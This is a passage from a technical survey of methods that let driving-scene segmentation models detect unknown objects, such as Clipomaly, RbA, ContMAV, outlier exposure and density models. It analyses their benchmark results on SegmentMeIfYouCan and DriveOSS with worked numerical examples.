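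### Finding objects that are not on the list

Two recent methods for driving scenes keep the 19 Cityscapes names and use CLIP to look for regions that none of them fits.

#### Clipomaly

Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation*, present Clipomaly, which extends the list separately for each image. It works in three steps:

1. A version of CLIP fine-tuned on Cityscapes compares every pixel with the 19 names. Clipomaly computes the entropy of the resulting probabilities and groups pixels with high entropy into an unknown region.
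2. It collects candidate names, either from a large dictionary or from RAM, a separate network that lists the things in a picture. It then picks the candidate that best matches the unknown region.
3. It segments the image again with the 19 names plus the new one, and marks every pixel with the new name as unknown.

The new name doesn't have to be right. If Clipomaly calls the sofa "mattress", the sofa still counts as unknown because "mattress" is not one of the 19 names. The more serious weakness is in the first step, which could miss a sofa that matches "truck" much better than the other 18 names, because such a sofa has low entropy.

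Clipomaly also treats the 10% of pixels with the highest entropy as examples of the unknown region, even in an ordinary street scene. This could cause many false alarms, but the final segmentation seems to correct most of them. On Cityscapes, adding new names lowered the mIoU only from 69.8% to 69.6%. On BDD-Anomaly, another driving dataset, it fell further, from 64.2% to 62.4%.

#### The road-aware method

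*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) builds on Maskomaly, the Mask2Former method by Ackermann and Sakaridis. The new method takes the mask that normally covers the road, fills in its outline and looks for gaps inside. It turns each gap into a small image and uses CLIP to compare it with 19 prompts, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If any prompt's probability is above 0.8, the method treats the gap as a known object. Otherwise it gives the gap an anomaly score of 0.99.

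They also tried adding generic prompts such as "an unexpected object on the road". On LostAndFound images from the Fishyscapes benchmark, this raised the AP from 67.4% to 75.0%, compared with 17.2% for Maskomaly alone in their tests. On the other four test sets, the prompts changed the AP by less than half a percentage point.

Generic prompts can help here even when they aren't the best match, because they lower the probabilities of the other prompts. Suppose "truck" has a probability of 0.85 for a picture of the sofa, so the method accepts the sofa as known. If a generic prompt matches the picture equally well and shares the same softmax, both probabilities become 0.85/1.85, or 0.46, which is below 0.8, so the method now flags the sofa. Adding "object" changed nothing in the earlier example, where the highest similarity decided the label.

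CLIP checks only the gaps in the road mask, so it never examines the sofa if Mask2Former includes it in the road. A large sofa close to the car may also reach beyond the far edge of the road in the image, which would cut into the mask's outline rather than leave a gap inside it. Yan and Elger identified the road mask by its position among the 100 outputs of one trained network, so a retrained network would probably need a new search.

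#### Results and computing cost

The table gives AP and FPR95 for Clipomaly with each source of names and for the road-aware method with generic prompts.

| Test set | Clipomaly with RAM | Clipomaly with a dictionary | Road-aware method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly, 60 images | 84.7%, 14.9% | 76.5%, 27.4% | 75.6%, 28.9% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan anomaly track, 10 validation images | 94.7%, 9.5% | 93.9%, 4.0% | 92.9%, 2.9% |
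| SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle track, 30 validation images | | | 93.2%, 0.4% |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound, 100 images | | | 75.0%, 11.2% |

On the 100 hidden test images of the anomaly track, Clipomaly with RAM reached an AP of 92.2% and an FPR95 of 8.8%. It had a higher AP than the class-similarity network by Sodano and colleagues (90.2%) but a worse FPR95 (3.8%), although Reichard and colleagues say that it outperforms that network. They argue that false alarms matter less for Clipomaly because the flagged pixels still get a meaningful name. That seems right if the name is "puddle", but a planner that brakes for anything unknown would still brake for the puddle.

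Language does not give these methods a clear lead over closed-set networks with a good anomaly score. In Yan and Elger's comparison on RoadAnomaly, Nayal and colleagues' score reached an AP of 78.5% and an FPR95 of 11.8% without any text. Its AP was higher than the road-aware method's, and its FPR95 was lower than that of either language-based method. Clipomaly's distinctive contribution is naming the objects, which it does fairly well with RAM. Its names scored 0.69 with RAM and 0.44 to 0.50 with dictionaries for similarity in meaning to hand-written labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

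Neither paper reports a running time. Reichard and colleagues say RAM needs a lot of computation and may be impractical in a vehicle, but the dictionary version they suggest instead loses about eight points of AP on RoadAnomaly. Yan and Elger call their method lightweight because it needs no retraining, but it runs CLIP on every gap as well as a large Mask2Former network. They used a desktop graphics card, an RTX 4080. For comparison, SAM 3 has about 850 million parameters and takes 30 milliseconds per image on an H200, a data-centre processor. It handles one phrase at a time, so checking a long list takes many queries.

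## Methods that let a model answer "unknown"

### An added "other" class

The most direct way to let a Cityscapes model reject the sofa is to add a twentieth output, "other", and train that output on the void pixels that conventional training skips. The formulas stay the same, and argmax can now return "other".

But the model then learns "other" like any known class, by fitting a weight vector to the mixed contents of the void areas. A sofa that shares features with something in those areas may be labeled "other", but the loss doesn't train the model to use that label for objects that resemble nothing in the training images.

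Sodano and colleagues list results for this method on BDDAnomaly, a dataset made by removing all images with trains, motorcycles or bicycles from the training part of a larger driving dataset and using them for testing. The added class has an AP of 1.1% and an FPR95 of 40.1%, the worst of six methods on both measures. Even maximum softmax does better, with 3.7% and 24.5%.

The AP of 1.1% calls for some caution. On the variant of the dataset in which bicycles are a known class, the same method has an AP of 75.3%, though its FPR95 is worse, at 68.1%. The AP of maximum softmax also rises, from 3.7% to 80.1%. Treating one more class as known is unlikely to explain such large changes, so the two sets of figures probably come from different evaluation procedures. The ranking is therefore more informative than the values, and the added-class method ranks last on both datasets.

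It also does badly at telling unknown classes apart. When Sodano and colleagues grouped the "other" pixels by their features, the best-matching groups had an IoU of 0 for trains, about 32% for motorcycles and about 33% for bicycles.

### Training with stand-ins

Outlier exposure takes its examples of unknown objects from another dataset. Typically, developers cut objects out of COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, paste them into Cityscapes streets and train the finished model a little further on the result. Some methods give these stand-ins a class of their own. Others keep the 19 outputs and train the model to be unsure about the pasted pixels, for example by adding this loss for each of them:

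$$L_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k$$

The loss is cross-entropy with a target of $1/K$ for every class, so the derivative for each logit is $p_k - 1/K$. With $K = 19$, if the model gives a pasted sofa a truck probability of 0.997, the derivative for truck is 0.997 − 0.053 = 0.944, so the next training step lowers the truck logit and raises the other 18. The derivatives sum to zero, so this loss evens out the logits without pushing them all down.

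This kind of training can have a large effect. When Shoeb and colleagues applied it to their DINOv2 model, with stand-ins from COCO, the AP of softmax entropy rose from 42.7% to 81.5% on the obstacle track and from 36.9% to 85.4% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. FPR95 fell to about 1% on both.

#### Whether the objects are still unknown

COCO includes couches as a category. If some of the pasted objects were couches, the model has already learned that couches are not among the 19 classes, so detecting one on the road is ordinary recognition. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether objects still count as unknown after a model has trained on them. They also worry that the model may overfit to these training objects, or generalise too far and flag known objects as unknown.

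Training on stand-ins might teach a model a broad notion of "an object that does not belong here", which it could then apply to kinds of object that nobody pasted in. One could test this by removing from the stand-ins every category that appears in the test images. Methods differ in which stand-ins they use, but according to Shoeb and colleagues, there is little research on how this choice affects the results. The test sets also cover few kinds of object. A high score after outlier exposure is therefore good evidence that a model can detect objects like the stand-ins, but much weaker evidence that it can detect crash debris.

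A model trained on pasted objects may also learn to detect their cut edges or wrong lighting. Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes Static, a well-known test set, out of their comparison partly because its unknown objects are pasted in too.

Stand-ins are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. In the comparison of published methods, the six with the highest AP on the obstacle track all use them. But PixOOD has the highest AP on LostAndFound-NoKnown, 85.1%, without stand-ins. It instead models how the DINOv2 features of each known class vary. PEBAL, which uses stand-ins, reaches only 5.0% on the obstacle track.

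### Flagging what every known class rejects

RbA, short for "rejected by all", needs no new class and can work without stand-ins. It starts from the 19 class scores $q$ that Mask2Former computes at each pixel. Nayal and colleagues define the anomaly score as

$$\text{RbA} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tanh(q_k)$$

where tanh keeps each class's contribution below 1. The score is close to zero when every class has a low $q$, and it becomes more negative as the classes claim the pixel more strongly. The table compares it with a simpler rule that uses only the highest $q$, with the sign reversed so that higher values again mean "more likely unknown".

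| Pixel | Scores | Highest score, reversed | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | road 0.06, truck 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Middle of the road | road 0.98 | −0.98 | −0.75 |
| Kerb | road 0.50, sidewalk 0.45 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Sofa that resembles a truck | truck 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.72 |

Both rules rank the ordinary sofa as the most suspicious pixel. The simpler rule ranks the kerb second, which is the kind of false alarm at class boundaries described earlier. RbA avoids this because it adds the kerb's two moderate class scores together. Neither rule catches the last sofa, which scores high for one known class. RbA gives it about the same value as the pixel in the middle of the road.

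Much of RbA's performance comes from the network it runs on. On RoadAnomaly, using the highest class score from the same Mask2Former network to detect unknown objects gives an AP of 77.3% and an FPR95 of 16.9%. Without stand-ins, RbA improves these to 78.5% and 11.8%, so it mainly reduces false alarms. When Nayal and colleagues replaced the part of the network that computes image features with an older design, ResNet-101, RbA's AP fell to 38.1%. With WideResNet-38, another older design, AP fell to 21.6% and FPR95 was 90%.

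#### RbA with stand-ins

Nayal and colleagues can also train the score directly. For each pasted pixel they add the loss

$$L = \Bigl(\max\bigl(0,\ \alpha + \sum_{k}\tanh(q_k)\bigr)\Bigr)^2$$

with $\alpha = 5$. The sofa with a truck score of 0.90 has a loss of 5.72², or about 33. The loss reaches its minimum of 25 when all 19 scores are zero, so it pushes every class score down at once, which neither cross-entropy nor the entropy loss does. They drew the stand-ins from only 300 COCO images and retrained just 0.21% of the network's parameters.

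In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, RbA has an AP of 95.12% on the obstacle track with stand-ins and 87.85% without. Stand-ins also lower its FPR95 from 3.33% to 0.08%. The original RbA paper, by Nayal and colleagues, reports the same AP without stand-ins but only 91.8% with them. The higher AP may come from a later or larger version of the model, since Shoeb and colleagues mention a bigger image encoder than the one in the original paper.

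RbA does less well on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where its AP is 79.3% and its FPR95 is 22.6% even with stand-ins. Ackermann and Sakaridis found that the masks of known classes often cover the obstacles in such images, which may be one reason.

### ContMAV

ContMAV (Sodano et al., 2024) changes the features themselves. It has one encoder and two decoders, which turn the encoder's features into a value or vector for every pixel. The semantic decoder labels the known classes and measures how typical each pixel is of them. The contrastive decoder learns to separate pixels of known classes from void pixels.

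#### Class averages and spreads

The semantic decoder produces the usual logits, here written as a vector $f$ with one entry per class. After each pass through the training data, the method computes the average $\mu_k$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of these vectors over all correctly labelled pixels of class $k$. In the next pass, an extra loss pulls every pixel towards the average of its own class. In use, the method scores how well a pixel fits each class,

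$$s_k = \exp\Bigl(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \frac{(f_j-\mu_{k,j})^2}{\sigma_{k,j}^2}\Bigr)$$

and takes $u_{\text{sem}} = 1 - \max_k s_k$ as its first estimate that the pixel is unknown. This is the Gaussian score from the class-similarity experiment. A sofa pixel that lies 1.5 standard deviations from the truck average in two dimensions and matches it in the rest has a truck score of $e^{-2.25}$, or 0.11. If no other class fits better, $u_{\text{sem}}$ is 0.89.

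But real pixels deviate in more than two dimensions. By the definition of the standard deviation, the squared deviations of correctly labelled pixels average $\sigma^2$ in every dimension. A road pixel that deviates by one standard deviation in all 19 dimensions has a score of $e^{-9.5}$, or 0.00007, so its $u_{\text{sem}}$ is even higher than the sofa's. The score can work well only if most road pixels lie much closer to the average than $\sigma$ implies, and a minority of outliers inflates $\sigma$.

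#### The contrastive decoder

The contrastive decoder gives each pixel a second vector $g$ and uses its length. For pixels of known classes, training penalises a squared length below 1. For void pixels, it penalises any length above zero. (A further loss points the vectors of different known classes in different directions.) A short vector therefore suggests an unknown object, and the second estimate is

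$$u_{\text{cont}} = \max\bigl(0,\ 1-\|g\|^2\bigr)$$

Sodano and colleagues found that 86.5% of the vectors for known classes had a length between 0.8 and 1.2, and that 79.9% of the vectors for unknown pixels were shorter than 0.4.

The ContMAV paper describes its method as needing no additional training data. This is true, but the method does train on examples of unknown content. It therefore resembles outlier exposure, with void pixels from the same street scenes standing in for unknown objects. The paper acknowledges that the contrastive decoder would perform worse on a dataset without void pixels.

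#### The fused score

ContMAV averages the two estimates and flags a pixel as unknown if the result is above 0.6. Suppose the sofa pixel has a squared length of 0.3, so $u_{\text{cont}}$ is 0.7. Averaging this with its $u_{\text{sem}}$ of 0.89 gives 0.80, so the method flags the pixel. A pixel on an odd-looking truck with the same $u_{\text{sem}}$ but a squared length of 0.9 has an average of 0.50 and stays known. Neither estimate can exceed 1, so if one decoder gives a pixel 0, the average is at most 0.5 and the method cannot flag it.

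The following results on BDDAnomaly show how much the combination matters.

| Estimate used | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoder only | 91.8% | 69.7% |
| Class averages and spreads only | 94.2% | 55.8% |
| Both | 96.1% | 6.9% |

Each estimate alone finds most of the unknown area, but catching the rest produces very many false alarms. Their errors seem to differ, so averaging the two estimates removes most of those false alarms.

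These three rows come from one set of tests and can be compared with each other. That set also includes a softmax baseline with an AP of 46.9%, but this baseline flags a pixel when at least two activations exceed a threshold, which is a different rule from the maximum softmax score behind the 3.7% result. The difference between 3.7% and 96.1% does not measure ContMAV's improvement.

Sodano and colleagues report that AP drops to 86.6% with a threshold of 0.4 and to 89.1% with 0.8. This also raises questions about the absolute values, because AP already averages over all thresholds and should not depend on the choice of one. Perhaps they applied the threshold before calculating AP.

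#### How new classes form

When ContMAV flags a pixel, it compares the pixel's vector with the averages of the unknown classes it has found so far. If the nearest average is close enough, the pixel joins that class and updates the average. Otherwise, the pixel starts a new class. The first sofa pixel would start a class, later sofa pixels would join it, and a deer would ideally start another.

On BDDAnomaly, ContMAV reached an IoU of 62.4% for trains, 62.2% for motorcycles and 56.8% for bicycles. A network trained on all three classes reached 72.3%, 69.3% and 60.9%, so ContMAV came fairly close without any labelled examples of them. Without the loss that pulls pixels towards their class averages, its IoU fell to 48.1% for trains and 39.9% for bicycles.

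The scoring is lenient, though, because each true class counts only with the discovered class that matches it best. The number of classes also depends heavily on how close is "close enough". With a setting of 0.6 the method found four new classes where three would be correct. It found one with 0.3 and twelve with 0.9. (Oddly, a larger permitted distance should produce fewer classes, not more, so the setting may really apply to a similarity rather than a distance.)

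### Con2MAV and a third decoder

ContMAV's class averages have one dimension per known class. That means 19 dimensions for Cityscapes but only a handful for a model with a short class list, which may be too few to distinguish many new classes. Con2MAV, its successor in the PANIC paper by Sodano and colleagues, therefore computes the averages one layer earlier, where the number of features is fixed. It also replaces the hand-set threshold with a rule based on standard deviations and flags a pixel only if both decoders classify it as unknown. A third decoder separates individual objects.

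Sodano and colleagues trained on four classes from SUIM, a set of underwater images, and held out three. The mIoU on the held-out classes rose from 43.1% with ContMAV to 62.2% with Con2MAV. On BDDAnomaly it rose only from 60.5% to 61.6%, and the result for bicycles got worse.

Con2MAV is still far from solving the problem, as its results on PANIC's hidden test images show. Its FPR95 is 35.3%, about half of ContMAV's 66.4%, but at a threshold that catches 95% of the unknown pixels, it would still flag more than a third of the known ones. Its mIoU on new classes is 20.2%. PANIC has 58 unknown classes, while BDDAnomaly has three, all vehicle types, so good results on BDDAnomaly are weak evidence that a method can sort the contents of a real street.

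Varvarigos, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling*, extend the original ContMAV in another direction. They argue that class averages and vector lengths miss small local irregularities, such as odd texture or a half-hidden object. Their additional "sensitivity decoder" looks for these in the encoder's features at three resolutions. It outputs a value $y$ between 0 and 1 for each pixel and learns from void pixels and from patches pasted into the training images. The final score is

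$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}u_{\text{sem}} + \tfrac{1}{4}u_{\text{cont}} + \tfrac{1}{4}y$$

On BDDAnomaly, their full model raised AP from 41.8% to 44.3% and lowered FPR95 from 67.4% to 64.9%, compared with their rerun of ContMAV. Only part of this improvement comes from the new decoder, since they also changed other training losses. Adding the decoder alone lowered FPR95 by 1.2 points.

The baseline, ContMAV, had an AP of 96.1% and an FPR95 of 6.9% in its original paper, but 41.8% and 67.4% in the rerun. Varvarigos and colleagues attribute their lower accuracy on known classes to differences in training schedule, image augmentation and hardware. Those differences seem too small to explain a 54-point gap in AP. The test images may also differ, because Varvarigos and colleagues report 1,935 images and the PANIC paper lists 810. Until someone reconciles the two results, neither is a firm estimate of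 how well ContMAV works, and a 2.5-point improvement over it is small compared with that uncertainty.

The procedure also rescales each of the three estimates within every image to run from 0 to 1. Even in a street image with no unknown objects, at least one pixel therefore gets a 1 from each decoder. A threshold of 0.99 on the combined score limits these false detections, because a pixel has to be near the top on all three estimates to pass it.

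### Density models and image resynthesis

A density model estimates how common a feature vector $f$ is among known pixels and uses $-\log p_{\text{known}}(f)$ as the anomaly score. In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, an early density method reaches an AP of 61.7% on LostAndFound-NoKnown but only 0.8% on the obstacle track, where the images look less like Cityscapes. Unusual members of known classes are also rare, so they can get high anomaly scores too. Density models can even rate images from another dataset as more likely than those they were trained on.

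Dividing by a second density reduces the first problem. The score becomes

$$\log p_{\text{unknown}}(f) - \log p_{\text{known}}(f)$$

Suppose an odd truck and a sofa both have a known density of 0.001, so a plain density model cannot distinguish them. If the unknown density is 0.0001 for the truck and 0.01 for the sofa, the log-ratios of unknown to known density are −2.3 and 2.3. UEM uses such a ratio and reaches an AP of 94.4% on the obstacle track and 81.0% on LostAndFound-NoKnown. But the ratio requires an estimate of $p_{\text{unknown}}$, which UEM learns from stand-ins for unknown objects, so the doubts about outlier exposure apply here too. UEM also works better when a classifier estimates the ratio. With two density models instead, its AP on the obstacle track is 88.3%.

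Image resynthesis uses the model's wrong labels to find unknown objects. A second network generates a street image from the label map alone, and a comparison with the photograph shows where the two differ. If the model labelled a sofa as road, the generated image has asphalt where the photograph has upholstery. The method fails when the generated image is poor elsewhere, since a badly generated tree also differs from the photograph. In Shoeb and colleagues' comparison, the early version has an AP of 37.7% on the obstacle track and 57.1% on LostAndFound-NoKnown.

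Later methods reconstruct only the road. One of them, JSRNet, reaches 74.2% on LostAndFound-NoKnown but 28.1% on the obstacle track, perhaps because it never learned what roads look like in snow or at night. Its successor DaCUP, which models a wider range of road surfaces and filters out false alarms, reaches about 81% on both. Resynthesis is still slow because labelling, painting and comparing have to run in sequence for every image.

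### The cost to known classes

Training a model to reject unknown objects can make it worse at labelling known ones. In tests by Shoeb and colleagues, training with stand-ins for unknown objects lowered mIoU by 1.6 points for the entropy method and by 2.5 points for RbA. Because mIoU is an average over classes, it doesn't show which classes got worse. With 19 classes, a 2.5-point drop in the average is a total loss of 47.5 points, which could be a small loss in every class or a large loss in one or two rare classes such as train.

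Nayal and colleagues report almost no loss for RbA, from 82.25% to 82.20%. In the same tests, two other methods trained with stand-ins fell to 80.3% (DenseHybrid) and 75.3% (PEBAL). The disagreement about RbA may be due to how much of the network each team retrained. If so, RbA's loss would be small partly because Nayal and colleagues retrained only 0.21% of the network, and the size of the loss would depend more on the training procedure than on the method.

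ContMAV trains for both tasks from the start and scores 0.3 points lower on Cityscapes than the same network without the open-world parts. Con2MAV is better at discovering new classes but loses more, dropping 2.8 points on Cityscapes, from 71.1% to 68.3%, and 8.6 points on SUIM. The papers do not isolate the reason for the larger loss.

Wrongly flagged pixels can further reduce accuracy on known classes once a system acts on the flags. If a method flags 3% of the pixels of a perfectly labelled class as unknown, that class loses 3 points of IoU.

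Shoeb and colleagues consider even a small loss of accuracy on known classes highly undesirable because known objects appear far more often than unknown ones. UEM avoids this loss by leaving the original model unchanged and adding a separate module that computes the anomaly score, which requires extra computation. Its results on the obstacle track are nearly as good as those of RbA with stand-ins, and its FPR95 on LostAndFound-NoKnown is much better, at 1.5%. So detecting unknown objects does not seem to require losing accuracy on known classes, at least not at the level these two test sets measure.

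### When unknown objects can be learned at all

None of these methods is guaranteed to work on objects nobody anticipated. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) examines whether such a guarantee is possible. In its setting, the training data contain only known classes, but a share $\alpha$ of the test data comes from unknown ones. The problem is learnable if some training procedure, given enough data, gets arbitrarily close to the lowest error that the chosen family of models allows, for every combination of known and unknown data under consideration.

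The error of a model $h$ on the mixed test data is

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{known}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{unknown}}(h)$$

They prove that learning requires the lowest possible $R_\alpha$ to equal the same weighted sum of the lowest possible $R_{\text{known}}$ and the lowest possible $R_{\text{unknown}}$, so the family must contain models that are (almost) as good as possible on both kinds of data at once.

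This condition fails when known and unknown objects share features. Suppose trucks are a known class and sofas are not, and 10% of truck pixels have exactly the same features as 30% of sofa pixels. No model can label both groups correctly, even if it labels every other pixel correctly. Calling the shared features "truck" mislabels 30% of sofa pixels, and calling them "unknown" mislabels 10% of truck pixels. If half of the test pixels are sofa and the rest are truck, "truck" gives a 15% error rate and "unknown" gives 5%. If only a tenth are sofa, "truck" gives 3% and "unknown" gives 9%. The better choice depends on how common sofas are and how much they overlap with trucks, and a model can't learn either from pictures of trucks.

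The network that gave dogs the same features as cats had this problem. A better encoder can sometimes remove such an overlap, because the photographs differ. It cannot help when an object is so far away that its few pixels could equally well show a truck.

Fang and colleagues show that learning can fail even when known and unknown inputs never overlap, if the number of possible inputs is unlimited and the family of models has limited complexity. Known and unknown inputs can then alternate in patterns too intricate for any model in the family to separate. Fang and colleagues also prove that learning can succeed in some cases, for example when the set of possible inputs is finite and the family can represent the necessary divisions.

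Digital images are finite in this sense, but a grey patch of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 brightness levels already has about $10^{241}$ possible versions, so "enough data" can be far more than anyone could collect.

The impossibility results apply to methods that must succeed against every unknown distribution the definition allows. A car meets a much smaller range of unknowns, such as lost cargo, animals and debris, and nobody chooses them to defeat the model. A method can therefore work well on real roads, but only by relying on some assumption about what will appear there. Outlier exposure relies on new objects resembling the stand-ins in some useful way, and RbA relies on new objects getting low scores for every known class. Training data from the known classes cannot confirm either assumption, so developers have to test both on objects the model has never seen, even as stand-ins.

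## How well unknown objects are caught under realistic conditions

Total pixel accuracy is a poor measure of how a model handles unknown objects, because they usually cover a tiny part of the image. Suppose a share $p$ of the pixels is unknown, and a closed-set model mislabels a share $e$ of the known pixels. The model necessarily mislabels all the unknown ones too, so its total error is

$$E = (1-p)\,e + p$$

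With $e = 5\%$ and $p = 0.1\%$, the total error is 5.095%, although the model misclassifies every pixel of the sofa. Getting the whole sofa right would lower the error only to 4.995%. A developer could get the same improvement by reducing the error on known pixels from 5% to 4.9%.

Letting the model answer "unknown" can raise the total error. If it flags 95% of the sofa pixels but also 1% of the known pixels, all of which it had labelled correctly before, the error on known pixels rises to 6% and the total error rises from 5.095% to 5.999%. A developer who chose models by total accuracy would reject this one, although it finds almost the whole sofa.

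### Why a low false-alarm rate may not be low enough

The same model also raises far more false alarms than correct ones. The share of flagged pixels that really are unknown is

$$\frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.01\,(1-p)} = \frac{0.00095}{0.00095 + 0.00999} \approx 8.7\%$$

In an image of two million pixels, the model flags 1,900 of the 2,000 sofa pixels, plus almost 20,000 pixels of road, cars and buildings. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half of the flagged pixels to be sofa.

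Most street images contain no sofa. If one image in 1,000 does, $p$ averages 0.0001%, and only about one flagged pixel in 10,500 is unknown. This ratio doesn't measure how disruptive the false alarms are, because it counts every flagged pixel the same. Thin strips along the edges of cars may be easy to filter out, but a solid patch in the middle of the lane looks just like an obstacle.

### SegmentMeIfYouCan

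Many of the results in earlier sections come from the two tracks of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. Unknown objects fill 13.83% of all pixels in the anomaly track but only 0.12% in the obstacle track, according to the benchmark's paper.

The anomaly track consists of 100 images from the web, each showing a different scene with at least one object that fits no Cityscapes class. The objects are of 26 kinds, including animals and unusual vehicles, and can appear anywhere in the image. For the obstacle track, the team took 222 photographs and added 105 from earlier work. These images show objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Switzerland and Germany. Any object surrounded by road counts as an obstacle, whether or not its class is known, which avoids having to decide whether a rickshaw, for example, is a car. Pixels outside the road, about 61% of the total, are marked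 void and not scored.

The team keeps the test labels private so that developers cannot tune their methods to the test objects. Developers submit their predictions to a server. They receive only 10 labelled images for the anomaly track and 30 for the obstacle track, to check that their output works with the scoring code.

The region-based score compares each annotated object with the predicted regions that touch it. It divides their overlap by their union, but leaves out pixels that belong to other annotated objects. Suppose a sofa and an equally large armchair stand almost side by side, and one predicted region covers both. The ordinary IoU for the sofa would be about 50%, while the adjusted one would be close to 100%. This adjustment makes sense for driving, where finding everything in the way matters more than separating the objects from each other.

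#### The leading methods

Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, list these results on the hidden test images:

| Method | Anomaly track: AP, FPR95 | Obstacle track: AP, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| LARAD | 96.6%, 2.5% | 90.6%, 0.07% |
| UNO | 96.3%, 2.0% | 93.2%, 0.2% |
| UEM | 95.6%, 4.7% | 94.4%, 0.1% |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9%, 4.9% | 95.3%, 0.07% |
| OoDDINO | 85.6%, 7.7% | 94.5%, 0.05% |
| PixOOD | 68.9%, 54.3% | 88.9%, 0.3% |

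UNO extends Mask2Former with a query for unknown objects. LARAD trains partly on Cityscapes images in which its developers moved roadside objects onto the road, so that the network can't rely on unfamiliar texture alone. LARAD leads UNO by only 0.3 points on 100 images, which is too small a difference to mean much.

No method leads on both tracks, and the ranking changes again on other datasets. On the LostAndFound images from Fishyscapes, PixOOD has an AP of 93.6% and LARAD 77.8%. Mu and colleagues explain that LARAD relies on scene layout, which helps less with the very small, isolated obstacles in those images.

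*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) claims a new best result on the obstacle track with a method that doesn't train on stand-ins for unknown objects. The method estimates how typical each location's features are of the known classes and averages the anomaly scores over each object SAM 3 outlines. It then gives the lowest score in the image to everything SAM 3 recognises as road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation or sky. This removes false alarms, but if SAM 3 includes a sofa in its road mask, the sofa also gets the lowest score.

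FPR95 values from the two tracks are hard to compare because the unknown objects differ so much in size. UNO's FPR95 of 2.0% on the anomaly track means about 89% of the pixels it flags belong to unknown objects. At the same false-alarm rate, this share would be 13% on the obstacle track and less than 5% in the street with $p = 0.1\%$.

### What the benchmark scores leave out

The obstacle track and LostAndFound-NoKnown score only the road area. In a car, another network would first have to find that area. Shoeb and colleagues point out that the task then comes close to separating road from everything else. If the first network leaves the sofa outside the road area, the second never checks it.

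Laskar and colleagues (2025) show in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* that this restriction can make a large difference. They trained several methods on Cityscapes and tested them on Indian streets with unknown objects on or within two metres of the road. On their set of single images, PixOOD had an AP of 11.4% over the whole scene but 92.3% when only the road and the unknown objects counted. Its FPR95 fell from 73.7% to 5.1%. They note that roads look very similar in both datasets, so most of PixOOD's false alarms presumably came from other parts of the scene.

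Before scoring regions, the benchmark removes predictions smaller than 50 pixels. This reduces noise, but it also discards correct detections of distant objects. A sofa of 10 by 4 pixels would count as missed even if the model found all of it. The rule also hides scattered false alarms. A thousand false patches of 40 pixels each would lower AP but leave the region-based score unchanged.

Shoeb and colleagues also criticize how the benchmark handles thresholds. AP is computed without choosing a single threshold, but a car needs one to decide whether to treat a region as an obstacle. For the region-based score, the benchmark uses the threshold that gives the best pixel-level F1 score on the test labels. Developers of a real system rarely have many labelled unknown objects for choosing a threshold, and for some methods a slightly different threshold gives much worse results.

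New conditions can make a threshold unsuitable without changing AP. Suppose the anomaly scores of known pixels follow a normal distribution and the threshold lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so 1% of them exceed it. If snow raises every score, known and unknown, by one standard deviation, 9.2% of the known pixels exceed the threshold. The order of the pixels stays the same, so AUROC, AP and FPR95 do not change. But with $p = 0.1\%$, the share of flagged pixels that are unknown falls from 8.7% to about 1%.

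### DriveOSS

*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) tests methods with a threshold fixed in advance. Its dataset contains 12,661 annotated frames from a 128-beam roof-to-road laser scanner, recorded together with images from six cameras. The 52 driving sequences cover clear, cloudy, rainy, snowy and night conditions. The 19 known classes resemble those of Cityscapes.

The unknown objects include office chairs, cardboard boxes, ladders and shopping carts. The team placed some of them on or beside the road and came across others while driving. An object outside the known classes counts as unknown if it is on the drivable surface or right next to it. The scoring excludes permanent objects farther away, such as bus shelters.

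None of the methods is trained on the unknown objects. For each method, Yan and colleagues choose the threshold $\tau_{95}$ that catches 95% of the unknown points in a set of validation scenes. They then apply it unchanged to test scenes from other places. A point with an anomaly score above $\tau_{95}$ is labeled "unknown", and every other point keeps its known label.

#### Open-IoU

To score the combined output, they use open-IoU, which for class $k$ is

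$$\text{open-IoU}_k = \frac{TP_k}{TP_k + FP_k^{\text{ow}} + FN_k^{\text{ow}}}$$

The formula has the same form as ordinary IoU, but $FP_k^{\text{ow}}$ also counts unknown points labelled $k$, and $FN_k^{\text{ow}}$ also counts points of class $k$ flagged as unknown.

In the earlier example with 20 sofa pixels labelled as road, the score for road was 94% without the sofa and 83% with it, which is the open-IoU. Suppose the model flags 19 of the sofa pixels and 10 of the 145 correctly labelled road pixels. The open-IoU rises to 135/156, or 87%, because removing 19 wrong road labels raises the score more than losing 10 correct ones lowers it.

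#### Results

The table shows mIoU on ordinary scenes, mIoU on the known classes in the test scenes, mean open-IoU over the known classes and, in the last column, IoU for the unknown objects. For LCPS and M4F3D, the last two columns use the anomaly score that gave the best mean open-IoU.

| Method | Ordinary scenes | Known classes in test scenes | With "unknown" allowed | Unknown objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
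| LIDO | 58.35% | 40.99% | 22.98% | 1.07% |
| LCPS, laser only | 51.94% | 33.75% | 20.75% | 0.61% |
| LCPS, laser and camera | 54.05% | 34.00% | 17.41% | 0.57% |
| M4F3D, laser only | 34.98% | 31.11% | 9.58% | 0.32% |
| M4F3D, laser and camera | 48.44% | 28.46% | 11.27% | 0.21% |

LIDO, which labels points and computes an anomaly score from their features, does best in every column. Its mIoU is 17.36 percentage points lower on the test scenes than on the ordinary scenes. Both figures exclude points on unknown objects, so mislabelling chairs or boxes doesn't lower the score. The test scenes come from different places, and 53% of their frames show night, clouds, rain or snow, compared with 29% in the ordinary scenes.

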